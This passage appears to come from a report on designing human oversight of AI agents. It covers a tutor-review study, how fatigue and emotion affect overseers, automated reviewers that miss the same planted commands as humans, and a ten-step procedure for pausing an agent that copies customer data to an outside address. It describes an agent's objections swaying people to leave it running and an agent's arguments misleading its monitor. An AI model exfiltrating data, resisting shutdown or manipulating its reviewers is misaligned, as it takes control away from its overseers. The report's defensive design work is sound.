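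*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, commenting on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. In week 9, the researchers made six changes, drawing on the design framework Faas and colleagues developed in their grading workshops.

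| Change | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Among the most valued changes; the work became more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Also highly valued; it created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| One update to the assistant, based on their feedback | Welcome, but they wanted continuing improvement |
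| A button for saving conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Let them intervene more directly, but created little connection because students were anonymous and couldn't reply |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers understanding the task and receiving feedback on it. Ratings for connection to other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, although the tutors liked the sharing page. They also remained unsure whether their reviews mattered. Some had noticed that they judged the same behaviour differently in different conversations, and they wanted a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply one, because someone in the organisation has to decide how the assistant should behave.

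The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study measured how the work felt to the tutors but not how many errors they caught, and one could improve without the other. Tutors liked being able to pick the most stimulating conversations, but those are not necessarily the most dangerous. An organisation that adds a filter for choosing conversations should still assign some at random.

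### Feelings worth keeping

A procedure that left overseers feeling nothing could make them worse at their jobs. In an interview published by the Rotman School of Management, Côté explains that anxiety caused by thinking through a decision can be a useful sign that caution is needed. Dorison and colleagues agree that fear arising from the decision itself is typically a helpful guide, but say it can mislead. For example, travellers at an airport would pay more for insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, although the second policy covers everything the first does. They recommend checking how often the feared event happens.

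An overseer who feels uneasy about a request should write down what worries her and look up how often similar requests have caused harm. If she can't find a reason for her unease, she can still ask for a second review, because it may come from a detail she noticed but can't yet explain.

### More checks, more fatigue

Every remedy that requires the overseer to do something adds to her work. An extra five-minute check on each of 400 daily requests would take her 33 hours. If only 2% of the requests are irreversible and she checks only those, the checks would take 40 minutes.

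Something then has to screen the other 392, most obviously another AI. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. But the testers, who refused 13.6% of all the planted commands, refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the automated check missed. People and the automated check therefore tended to miss the same commands, so a human reviewer may add less protection than one would expect from her overall catch rate.

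An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or feel sorry for an agent, but the agent's wording might still mislead it, and the two systems may share blind spots if the same developer built both. Using a model from a different developer, and showing it the proposed command and the user's instructions without the agent's arguments, would be safer. People would still have to test the reviewer on commands known to be dangerous and decide what it may approve alone. Automation reduces the number of decisions that depend on an overseer's state of mind, but the remaining ones may be the hardest.

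### A sample shutdown procedure

Suppose an agent that manages a customer database starts copying records to an outside address. The procedure below separates the pause, which takes seconds, from the decision about whether to restart the agent, which can wait until the next day. The company needs a way to serve customers while the agent is paused, or the disruption will discourage the overseer from pausing it.

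"Tested" means an experiment examined the measure with people dealing with an AI system or a robot. "Borrowed" means the evidence or practice comes from another field. None of the steps has evidence from real shutdown decisions.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the agent starts work, the company adopts a rule: pause it if it sends customer data to an unapproved address. | Untested |
| 2. When that happens, the overseer pauses the agent immediately, without a second signature. The system saves the agent's state so that staff can restart it. | Untested |
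| 3. From the moment she starts the pause, the software sends the agent's messages to a log instead of to her. | Tested with a robot, which people left on more often when it objected than when it was silent |
| 4. Two other people take over the decision. Both are within their hours limits, and either can decline because of tiredness. | Borrowed from nuclear plants |
| 5. Before they see any evidence, they learn that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed panel whose views they don't know. | Borrowed from experiments on anger and legal judgments |
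| 6. Each notes what she feels and what is causing it. | Borrowed from experiments on mood and anxiety |
| 7. Both examine records that a separate program collected. One of them has never talked to the agent and does not read its messages. | Untested |
| 8. Each writes down her decision before seeing the other's view or any AI recommendation. | Tested for AI recommendations, using advice about meals; untested for the other reviewer's view |
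| 9. The agent restarts only if both agree, and no earlier than the next morning. | Borrowed from legal waiting periods |
| 10. If anyone proposes deleting the agent permanently, a separate group first considers whether that could harm it. | Untested |
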